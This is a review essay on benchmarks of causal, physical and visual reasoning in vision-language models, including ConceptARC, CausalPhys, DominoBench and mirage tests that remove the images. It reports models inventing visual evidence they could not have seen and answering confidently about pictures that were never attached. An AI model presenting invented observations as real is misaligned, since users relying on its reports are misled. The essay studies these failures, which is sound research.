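| MiniGPT-4 | 0.700 | 0.991 | 0.537 |
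| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.917 | 0.958 | 0.742 |

Replacing the arrows with commas substantially helped only Qwen-VL-Chat and made MiniGPT-4 much worse, so the arrows were evidently not the main obstacle. The order of the tasks mattered more. Qwen-VL-Chat could usually turn its explanation into a chain once it had written the explanation, so most of its original gap came from having to write the chain first. MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 still had large gaps. They may have lacked the causal structure, or they may have been poor at writing any ordered list, and Hoang and Hasan concede that their experiments can't fully separate these explanations. People could check more directly by extracting the steps from each model's prose. If a model writes that the wind pushes the umbrellas until they fall, it has already supplied the chain in another form.

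Further training gave mixed results. Hoang and Hasan trained five of the models on 45,000 questions and answers, with chains for the intervention and counterfactual questions. On counterfactual questions, Qwen-VL-Chat's chain mark rose from 4.28 to 6.47 and LLaVA-CoT's from 1.60 to 3.70, but MiniGPT-4's fell from 2.05 to 0.54. MiniGPT-4's mark fell just as far when the researchers left the chains out of the training. They infer that training can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create one. They may be right, but MiniGPT-4 may instead have been trained badly, since models usually learn a simple format quickly and its chains got worse after thousands of examples.

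LLaVA-RLHF's blanks also fit the format explanation. The model shares its basic design with LLaVA-1.5, whose gap was only 0.05, but was trained further on human feedback to stop it from describing things that weren't in the picture. Hoang and Hasan suspect that this training suppressed unusual kinds of output. If they are right, the model may have kept its causal knowledge and lost only the tendency to write it in this form.

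Newer models do better. Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of −0.006, with an average mark of 8.46 for its chains. So not all vision-language models have the gap. Gemini's result is weaker evidence of causal understanding, because many of the chains need only common sense; for example, anyone can say what a strong wind does to beach umbrellas without seeing the image.

### Correct grids and the rules behind them

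A model can answer correctly by using a rule that happens to work. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Because these rules are not causes, the puzzles test a model's reasons for its answers more than its knowledge of why things happen.

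*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the puzzles. The models received each puzzle both as images and as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

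In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, given the text version, ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples only by coincidence, because the colour numbers were arbitrary. In another puzzle, about which shape lay at the bottom of a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. Both rules are shortcuts like those that image classifiers learn, but here the models stated them in writing.

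The table shows how often each of the four combinations of grid score and rule judgement occurred when the models could also write and run Python programs. "Other rule" includes unintended rules, wrong rules and a few that the researchers couldn't classify.

| | Correct grid, intended rule | Correct grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55% | 21% | 2% | 22% |
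| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44% | 11% | 13% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 44% | 17% | 2% | 37% |
| o3, images | 20% | 9% | 20% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4% | 3% | 10% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5% | 1% | 19% | 75% |

With text, o3 produced 76% of the grids correctly, slightly more than people's 73%. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The true figure for people could be somewhat higher, because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of people's rules.

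With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Gemini stated the rule in 24% of the puzzles but got 6% of the grids right. Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's usable responses and 77% of Gemini's. Python raised o3's score with images from 6% to 29%, probably because o3 could use image-processing programs to examine the grids. As in the physics problems of SeePhys Pro, the models reasoned better than their answers to the picture versions suggested.

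The comparison with people is limited because they saw only the images, and someone given rows of numbers might also look for patterns in the numbers. Classifying the rules also required judgement, although pairs of markers agreed about 85% of the time. When the researchers repeated some of the text puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases, so the figures describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies for particular puzzles. The stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the responses the researchers could assess, but this doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

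Newer models solve most puzzles of this kind. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether they can also use a puzzle's rule in other ways, much as Mancoridis and colleagues did with haiku and rhyme schemes. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. On 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each got 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids right. These three models and two others passed all five additional tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

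Part of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each of five unrelated tasks 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. The change in ranking is more informative. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on ordinary grids, 73% to 63%, but Kimi passed all five tasks nearly twice as often, 39% to 21%.

*PotARCin* also reports that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, since a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The result confirms that a model can write a rule as working code and still make mistakes when applying it in another task. The study has no human scores for the five tasks, so it doesn't show how often people would make such mistakes.

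A model that gets one test grid right may still get the next one in the same puzzle wrong. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them as text to eight models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. At least one of the eight models solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so most of the puzzles could be solved in full. A model that has fully grasped a rule should be able to apply it to every grid, apart from occasional slips, so many of Qwen's correct grids must have come from a partial rule or from a correct one that it applied unreliably.

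### Correct diagnoses with flawed reasons

Flawed reasons matter more in medicine, because a doctor may act on the reason as well as the diagnosis. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that an early vision-language model could match experts' accuracy on questions about medical images while giving flawed rationales for some of its correct answers. For example, a model might name the right skin disease because the patient's history suggests it, but describe a rash that isn't in the photograph. A test that scores only the diagnosis would mark this answer correct, even though the model hadn't recognised what the image showed.

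Most later studies have compared accuracy across different inputs without grading the reasoning behind correct answers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* reviews several of them. Huppertz and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% when the prompt added context, but that it relied heavily on the context and frequently made up findings. Albaqshi and colleagues tested six models on 56 neuroradiology cases and found accuracies of 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone and 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text.

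Because the models improve when given text, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that they have interpreted the scan. That improvement is not a fault in itself, since doctors also diagnose better when they know a patient's history. The invented findings are more worrying, because they can make a diagnosis that came from the text look as though it came from the image. These results don't establish how often current models reach correct diagnoses for bad reasons. Measuring this would require specialists to mark the reasons separately from the diagnoses, as Jin and colleagues did.

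### What a single accuracy score leaves out

Scoring recognition and explanation on the same images can rule out poor recognition as the cause of a failure. BLIP's large version was right about the objects and activities in 95.5% of the VQA-Causal images, and wrong about causal order 51.3% of the time. These figures add up to 146.8%, so in at least 46.8% of cases the model must have recognised the contents and still chosen the wrong order. Poor recognition can't explain those errors, but the causal score alone couldn't have shown this.

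In the ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues, o3 scored 29% with images, including the 9% of puzzles in which it produced the correct grid without the intended rule. The score leaves out another 20% in which o3 found the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Better vision might fix many of those wrong grids, but it wouldn't stop the model from using rules that work only by coincidence.

A score for explanations alone can also mislead. A model might mistake a pale, overcast sky for a clear one and then explain Rayleigh scattering correctly. A test that scored only the explanation would count this recognition error as a failure of reasoning.

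## Tests of physical and causal prediction against simulators and people

Researchers can also test causal knowledge by asking a model to predict what will happen. Someone who knows why a seesaw tips should be able to say what a heavier weight on one side would do. On an account like Khalifa's, knowing such things is most of what it means to know why. Predictions are also easier to mark than explanations, because a simulator can supply the correct answer and fluent wording doesn't affect the score.

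Still, the ability to predict and the ability to explain don't always go together. LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of distances, predicts how far objects fall without explaining anything. A meteorologist can explain why storms form and still be wrong about whether one will reach a particular town on Friday. A wrong prediction is therefore stronger evidence of a missing explanation when the prediction was easy.

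### Levers, mirrors and causal graphs

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) cites earlier studies, including one by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025), in which vision-language models did worse than people at tasks such as judging whether a tower of blocks is stable and identifying what caused an event.

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with multiple-choice questions about centre of mass, the balance of levers, and inertia, which is an object's tendency to stay at rest or keep moving. GPT-5 scored 70% on centre of mass, 76% on levers and 77.5% on inertia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.5%, 62% and 50%. Both were among the newest models in the study but date from 2025, so the scores don't cover later models.

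The models often misread small details, such as the labels that gave the masses, and skipped steps in their reasoning. For example, some compared the masses on the left and right without checking whether the objects were on the lever. The appearance of the scenes also affected accuracy. On centre of mass, GPT-5 judged 70% of the real scenes correctly but only 35% of matching simulated ones, although the physics was the same. The scores move in steps of about 2.5 points, which suggests only about 40 questions for each principle, so smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

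In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the reasoning behind the answers. Their test, CausalPhys, has 3,062 multiple-choice questions about images and short videos. For each question, a person with a scientific or technical background drew a causal graph, in which arrows link objects, their attributes and events to whatever they directly affect. One question is whether two identical vases would nest. They wouldn't, because each vase's opening is narrower than its body.

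Each model wrote a short rationale and then chose an answer. A second language model checked whether the rationale mentioned each item in the graph and stated each causal link. GPT-4o answered 59% of the questions correctly, mentioned 68% of the items and stated 28% of the links. The other leading models, all from 2025 or earlier, had similar scores. Tang and colleagues conclude that models can identify the parts of a scene but fail to combine them into a causal structure.

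Part of that gap arises because a link has two ends. If GPT-4o mentioned each item independently 68% of the time, it would mention both ends of a link only 46% of the time. The scoring also counted only links that the rationale stated explicitly, and the rationale was limited to eight sentences. A person giving a short explanation would leave out links too, but the study has no human scores to show how many. The remaining shortfall, from 46% to 28%, supports the conclusion less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

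A training experiment shows more clearly that a model can become more accurate while stating fewer of the reasons for its answers. Training a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the correct answers alone raised its accuracy from 53% to 68% but reduced the share of causal links it stated from 21% to 9%. It also mentioned far fewer objects, so it may simply have stopped writing full rationales. Training on rationales that followed the causal graphs raised accuracy to 71% and the share of links stated to 26%.

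The 252 questions on optics were among the hardest, and most models got fewer than 40% of them right. A typical question shows computer monitors reflected in a mirror and asks where they really are. The correct answer is behind the camera and to the left.

Three models' answers to this question show that a model can choose correctly despite faulty reasoning. A flat mirror facing the camera shows things on the camera's left on the left side of the mirror. The monitors were on the camera's left, so their reflection must have been on the left too if this mirror roughly faced the camera. GPT-4o correctly placed the reflection on the left, but then applied the popular rule that mirrors swap left and right, and answered "back right". Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the correct rule but placed the reflection on the right, so it gave the same wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made both mistakes, which cancelled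 out, and it was the only one of the three to choose the correct answer.

### Two pictures that differ by a quarter of a square

DominoBench, which Ferrara released in November 2026, tests much newer models. Each of its 854 pictures is a simple line drawing on a grid, showing a chain reaction about to start. If a person labelled A pushes a ball, it sets off three to five mechanisms such as seesaws, pendulums and rows of dominoes. Other people stand or lie in the way. The question is always who would die, and a physics simulator supplies the answer. Ferrara rejected any scene in which small changes to the friction, the bounciness or the simulator's time step affected who died.

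The pictures form 427 *minimal pairs*, each with two test items that differ in one detail, which reverses the correct answer. In one pair, a small ball at the end of the chain drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. Spikes hang from that arm over C, who is lying on the ground. A stone counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide in the first picture and 1.5 in the second. The ball outweighs the narrower stone, so the spikes hit C. With the wider stone, the seesaw doesn't tip and C survives.

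Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong, predicting that C would survive in the first and die in the second. To find out what was missing, Ferrara asked about each picture with up to four levels of help, starting afresh each time:

1. The model gets no hint, although the standard instructions already ask it to check any quantity that could change the outcome.
2. A general hint tells it to consider the quantitative details in the picture.
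3. A pointer identifies the deciding step, in this case whether the ball can outweigh the counterweight.
4. A final hint gives the calculation and the numbers it needs.

The last hint for the seesaw is to multiply the ball's mass by its distance from the pivot. The mass is 0.47 and the distance is 4.35 squares, so the ball's turning effect is about 2.0. The hint also gives the turning effect that holds the empty seesaw's arm up in the first picture, which is 1.85. Since 2.0 is larger, the arm goes down. The model has to do the multiplication and comparison itself, then follow the rest of the chain. With this hint, Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures right.

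Ferrara tested 30 models. The two most accurate on the full set without hints were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both correctly judged the person whose fate differs between the two pictures in 75% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They got everyone's fate right in both pictures for 40% and 39% of the pairs. More models completed a smaller set of 124 pictures, with these results:

| | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Both pictures fully right, no hint | Both pictures fully right, with calculation |
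|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 90% | 16% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 50% | 3% | 8% |

Most of the frontier models improved a great deal with the calculation, reaching 80% to 92% on the deciding person. Small models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed near chance even with it. Pointing to the deciding step helped much less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% with no hint, 60% with the general hint, 65% with the pointer and 91% with the calculation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained more from the pointer, rising from 60% to 73%.

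Misreading the pictures could have explained the low unaided scores, so Ferrara replaced them with text giving the exact coordinates of everything in the scene. The three Claude 5.5 models scored between 57% and 59% on the deciding person with pictures and between 60% and 64% with text. A repeat run of Claude Opus 5.5 on the pictures changed its score by eight points, so a gain of this size could be noise. Ferrara concludes that misreading the picture explains few of the errors, and that the models lack the step from the scene to the number that decides the outcome. This conclusion is less certain for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, which the text comparison doesn't cover.

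The results for separate mechanisms also complicate it. In one mechanism, a ball with a notch cut out of it rolls over a person whose head sticks up through the floor. The notch starts at the top, and the person survives only if it points almost straight down as the ball passes. A ball of radius r that has rolled a distance S has made this many turns:

n = S / (2πr)

For a ball of radius 0.6, moving the person by a quarter of a square changes the angle of the notch by about 24 degrees, and the person survives only if the notch is within about 16 degrees of straight down. This would be very difficult to estimate by eye. The four Claude models that completed the full set scored 49% to 57% here without hints, which is near chance, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93% and GPT-6 Astra 91%. These two models must usually have worked out for themselves something close to the quantity that decides whether the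 person survives.

But the same two models scored 52% and 49% when a row of dominoes decided the outcome. This problem looks easier, because a domino reaches the next one only if the gap is shorter than the domino is tall, and the grid shows both lengths. With the written calculation, their scores rose only to 60% and 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 95%. On jumps over a wall, the calculation lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 93% to 72%. Following the calculation correctly always gives the right answer, so the model may have switched from a method that worked to one it made mistakes with. The GPT-6 models can find a deciding quantity unprompted, but whether they do depends heavily on the mechanism.

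Ferrara didn't test people. Most people would probably do badly after a glance at the seesaw, and even if they worked it out on paper, they would have to estimate quantities that a still picture doesn't show, such as how fast a ball arrives. A single picture can leave people unsure about much simpler events. In *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) showed 15 people one frame of a real object at the moment it was released or hit a surface. The recorded outcome was the most common prediction, but some people predicted different and equally plausible ones. DominoBench compares models with a simulator that is given all the necessary quantities, so it can't show that the models lack something people have.

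### What people infer at a glance

People do much better than models on everyday scenes that need no calculation. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected 522 questions that require viewers to infer something from an image or video, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a man stops running after a bus. They excluded questions that needed calculation or specialist knowledge, and those that viewers could answer just by looking closely at the right part of the image. They kept a question only if three rounds of reviewers agreed on its answer, and rejected 85% of the questions annotators had written.

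Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Choosing questions on which reviewers agreed must have raised the human score, but it can hardly account for a gap of 40 points. The 25 models don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, which Ferrara tested.

Three groups of questions are directly about causes. They ask what has already happened in a scene, what is making something move or change, and what will happen next. People got 97% of these right. The models scored as follows at their highest reasoning settings:

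| | What already happened | What is driving it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42% | 39% | 39% |

Each group has between 33 and 51 questions, so differences of a few points between the columns mean little. All the scores are far below people's.

In a *blind control*, the same test with the images removed, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so the wording alone is not enough to answer most of the questions. For this run, the model was instructed to say when it lacked the information to answer, which probably lowered its score. Even so, it answered some questions correctly by inventing evidence. When asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported this, it named a flash flood and described exposed roots and broken logs that it could not have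 seen. The question's mention of rescue workers and mud had narrowed the possible causes.

Some of the wrong answers from models that received the images contain sound causal reasoning. One question was whether the chains between some horses and a plough were bearing the plough's weight. GPT-6 Astra answered that they were not, because they hung in slack curves. A slack chain carries no load, but these chains were taut. In another question, a wheeled robot lies upside down, and the model has to say what would let it move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. That is true of robots in general, but this one first had to be turned over.

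In another case, GPT-6 Astra attributed a pile of broken gravestones and debris to an earthquake, although according to the reference answer the image doesn't show what caused the pile. An earthquake is a reasonable guess, but the model presented it as likely when several other causes would have left the same rubble.

### What looking again can repair

Guo and colleagues also ran four of the models inside coding agents, programs that let a model crop and enlarge an image, extract frames from a video and take measurements. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 31% to 51%, Claude Fable 5.1 from 41% to 58%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54% to 59%.

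Averaged over the four models, accuracy on what had already happened rose from 35% to 55%, which fits the idea that the models had missed evidence in the image. Closer inspection can find traces of a past event, such as a footprint, but it can't show an event that hasn't happened yet, and accuracy on what would happen next rose less, from 45% to 52.5%. The gain was also smaller for what was driving an event, where accuracy rose from 48% to 56%.

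Tools didn't help with depth either. Models often assume that two things which overlap in a picture are at the same distance from the camera, and they made this error 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. One question was where a light bulb hanging near a bald man would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him". With tools, it measured the bulb's position to a fraction of a pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It noted that the bulb would miss him if it was hanging further back, but dismissed the possibility. The measurement was precise, but a horizontal position in a photograph doesn't show distance from the camera.

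### Where the failure lies

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by their main cause. They classed 53% as failures of perception, such as mistaking which way someone is facing or whether something would fit. Another 41% were failures to infer what the picture doesn't show directly, such as an earlier event or someone's motive. The model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion in only 5%. Ferrara's results seem to place the fault in calculation instead. Removing the need to read the picture hardly helped, while supplying the deciding calculation helped a great deal.

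Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Guo and colleagues excluded calculation, so their models had few chances to fail at it but many to misread the scene. Ferrara used clean drawings on a grid and wrote out the rules of the world, so there was less to misread. His pairs also lie close to a tipping point, where a rough sense of what will happen is not enough, which left much more room for errors in calculation.

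The categories also overlap. When a model misjudges how fast a ball will arrive at a ledge, Ferrara counts this as a failure to produce the deciding quantity. Guo and colleagues count misjudging a hidden quantity from its visible traces as a failure to infer the unseen. They also place their largest single category, missing the decisive clue (21% of all errors), under inference, though missing a clue that is visible in the picture could equally be a perception error. Moving the category there would raise the share of perception errors from 53% to about 75%.

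The 5% for reasoning is probably too low. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged only about 40 tokens, which is rarely enough to show whether the model misread the scene or read it correctly but reasoned badly. In the mirror question from CausalPhys, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered "back right", and only their written reasoning shows that one used a false rule and the other misplaced the reflection.

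Guo and colleagues also report that on most questions that several models failed, about 80% of those models failed for the same reason. They take this as a sign that the failures are systematic. Part of the agreement may come from how the answers were classified, since the same model classified all the answers to a question and was given the same correct answer each time.

Ferrara's method gives better evidence about causes, because he changed what the models received and measured the effect. But his last hint combines the formula, the numbers shown in the picture and some numbers that aren't. A model might correctly try to compare turning effects and fail only because it can't estimate the weight of the empty seesaw. Ferrara acknowledges that he didn't measure how well models estimate such quantities. Giving some models only the formula and others only the numbers would show which they lack.

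In both studies, frontier models usually reach the right conclusion when given the relevant facts and the rule that connects them, though the GPT-6 models' results on dominoes are an exception. Frontier models have more trouble getting those facts from a picture. The SeePhys Pro results fit this, since the models solved more physics problems when the information was in words. But giving the coordinates in words barely helped the Claude models with chain reactions. Those scenes contain dozens of measurements, and a model has to work out which of them decides the outcome, whereas a school physics problem usually gives only the quantities needed to solve it.

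### Does missing a close call show a missing explanation?

A wrong answer about a single picture in DominoBench is weak evidence that a model lacks the explanation for the outcome. A physics teacher who can explain why seesaws tip may still be unable to say whether a particular seesaw will tip when the turning effects are 2.0 and 1.85. She knows from the explanation that the heavier side goes down and that a wider stone makes the arm less likely to fall, but she also needs the numbers to predict the outcome.

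The pairs provide better evidence, because a model with the right explanation should at least not get the effect backwards. Claude Opus 5.5 got it backwards with the seesaw, where its two answers imply that a heavier counterweight makes the other arm more likely to drop. It answered in separate sessions, so this may have been an unlucky pair of guesses, but the overall scores show how the right and reversed answers balance out.

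Let a be the share of pictures in which a model judges the deciding person correctly. Let R be the share of pairs in which it is right about that person in both pictures, and V the share in which it is wrong in both, which means that it has the effect backwards. In all the remaining pairs it gives the same answer twice, and is right once. So:

a = R + (1 − R − V)/2, and therefore R − V = 2a − 1

A model that guesses has an a of 0.5 and about as many right pairs as reversed ones. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the full set, a is 0.61, so right pairs outnumber reversed ones by 22% of all pairs. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a is 0.75 and the difference is 50%, so it must have been right about the deciding person in both pictures in at least half of the pairs. Its answers changed when the picture changed by a fraction of a square, usually in the correct direction. This is hard to explain if it only recognises a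 chain reaction and assumes that everyone in the way dies.

A test of explanation could show the model both pictures and ask which counterweight is more likely to save C, and why. It could also ask for a change that would save C. Answering these questions requires knowing the direction of the effect but not the exact threshold, so a model that failed them would have a more serious gap than one that misjudged a close call.

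Models should also detect when an outcome is finely balanced. Without hints, the four Claude models that completed the full set put the deciding person's chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the pictures. These confident predictions were right only 59% to 63% of the time. Someone who knew the outcome depended on two nearly equal turning effects, but couldn't calculate them, would give odds closer to even. The models' confidence suggests they often didn't identify what the outcome depended on, or didn't detect how finely balanced it was.

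Errors on the everyday questions are harder to excuse, because people find these questions easy and few of them depend on small differences. A robot on its back can't drive away, however its motors work. When GPT-6 Sol overlooks this, it probably has the knowledge that wheels must touch the ground but hasn't applied it to the robot in the picture. Wrong answers about the sky can likewise come from misjudging a particular case or from misunderstanding the physics. A thin haze can look white or bluish depending on the size of its particles, and a physicist who understands scattering could easily misjudge a borderline case from a photograph. But if a model predicted that a thick bank of ordinary cloud would turn blue when its droplets doubled in size, it would have the effect of droplet size backwards.

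## Tests that remove or alter the image

A model that explains a scene correctly may have used the picture, or it may have relied only on the question and what it learned in training. To check, researchers can remove the picture and ask again. If the answer and the rationale stay the same, the model didn't need the picture. Researchers can also alter the picture to show something unexpected, then see whether the model reports what the picture shows or what is usual.

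### Language priors in early tests

Language priors were already a problem in VQA, the 2015 test on which a network answered why-questions no better with the picture than without it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, and they rarely asked about things that weren't there.

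To make answers harder to guess from the question alone, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, its picture and 24 similar pictures. The workers chose a similar picture for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired cartoon scenes in this way for yes-or-no questions. A network that receives only the question has to give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one of them wrong. On the original test, the best network trained on the original data scored 60.4%, and a network that never received the pictures scored 48.2%. The best network's score fell to 54.2% on a balanced test built from these pairs.

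For 22% of the questions, workers couldn't find a suitable picture, such as one of a banana that wasn't yellow. Researchers can now make such pictures with image editors.

### Descriptions of missing pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked frontier models 200 questions about pictures, such as what number a car's licence plate showed, without attaching the pictures. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting a reply as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the instructions also told them to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

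The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked which celestial object a picture showed, one model named Saturn and cited its rings, another named Mars and a third named the Moon. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat applications, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment brought them back.

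These replies show that visual details in a rationale are not evidence that the model got them from a picture. The same behaviour may help explain the flawed rationales that Jin and colleagues found alongside correct medical diagnoses. But every question implied there was a picture, and failing to notice that a picture is missing is a different fault from ignoring one that is present.

### How much accuracy survives

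Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general. They define the *mirage score* of a model on a benchmark as:

mirage score = accuracy without the pictures / accuracy with the pictures

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, without the pictures. With the pictures it scored 76.0%, so its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, is 63%. MMMU-Pro's makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

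The four models tested had average mirage scores of 70% to 80%. Asadi and colleagues say that every model scored more without the pictures than it gained from having them, but their results include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it scored 32.1% without the pictures and gained 36.7 points with them.

The mirage score also gives credit for lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with the pictures and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 67%, although it has learned nothing from the text. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, c, from both scores:

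(accuracy without pictures − c) / (accuracy with pictures − c)

The questions in MMMU-Pro had four options, so c, the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%, and the correction lowers GPT-5.1's ratio from 63% to 45%. The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. One small model's uncorrected ratios on two other benchmarks were nearly equal, at 83% and 85%, but its corrected ratios were 27% and 66%.

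### Filtering the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models more fairly. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without pictures. The researchers then remove every question that at least one model got right, and test all the models with pictures on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard any remaining questions that it answers correctly, but they skipped this step when they compared three models.

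B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's results were:

| | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | With pictures, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |

The share of questions removed is a poor measure of how many questions give away their answers. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule with five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, less than the 70% that random guessing would have flagged. It flagged 17.5% of the open questions that didn't call for a yes or no, on which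 guessing rarely works.

The last column of the table is more informative. A model that ignored the pictures and always gave the same answers would score zero on the remaining questions, because it had already got them all wrong without the pictures. GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of them right on MMMU-Pro, so it must have used the pictures there. On MicroVQA it scored below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, possibly because it kept giving the wrong answers that the text had suggested. The pictures therefore helped it very little on those questions.

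### Telling the model that the picture is missing

Accuracy without images also depends on whether the model is told they are missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason, its score fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five.

They infer that a model told to guess uses only the obvious clues in the question, whereas a model that answers as if a picture were present also uses patterns it learned from similar tests. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher in tests without pictures when the instructions named the benchmark. But asking GPT-5.1 to guess may simply have made it put less work into its answers. The comparison used one model and one wording, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

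Ahmed and colleagues offer an account of how a model might answer as if it had a picture. It fills the gap with the pictures that the question makes likely:

p(answer | question, no picture) = Σ p(answer | question, picture) × p(picture | question)

The sum is over possible pictures. If someone asks why the sky is "this colour" and attaches no picture, the most likely picture is probably a blue sky, so the model explains Rayleigh scattering. This is an assumption about what models do, but it would explain why mirages are so specific.

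Whatever the cause, a blind control that announces the missing picture may underestimate how much the text gives away.

### A verdict on the models or on the tests?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, judges the models by these results. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, he concludes that many jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until researchers develop entirely new techniques. He leads with the study's most extreme result, on a test about chest X-rays.

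Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which can't receive images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the test's public training set. It outscored every frontier model on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

This result is strong evidence that the test is flawed. The questions and answer options must contain patterns that predict the right answer, so a high score is poor evidence that anyone has read an X-ray. The result is much weaker evidence about the frontier models, because the small model beat them by learning this test's patterns from 100,000 of its questions. Neither the frontier models nor the radiologists had practised on those questions.

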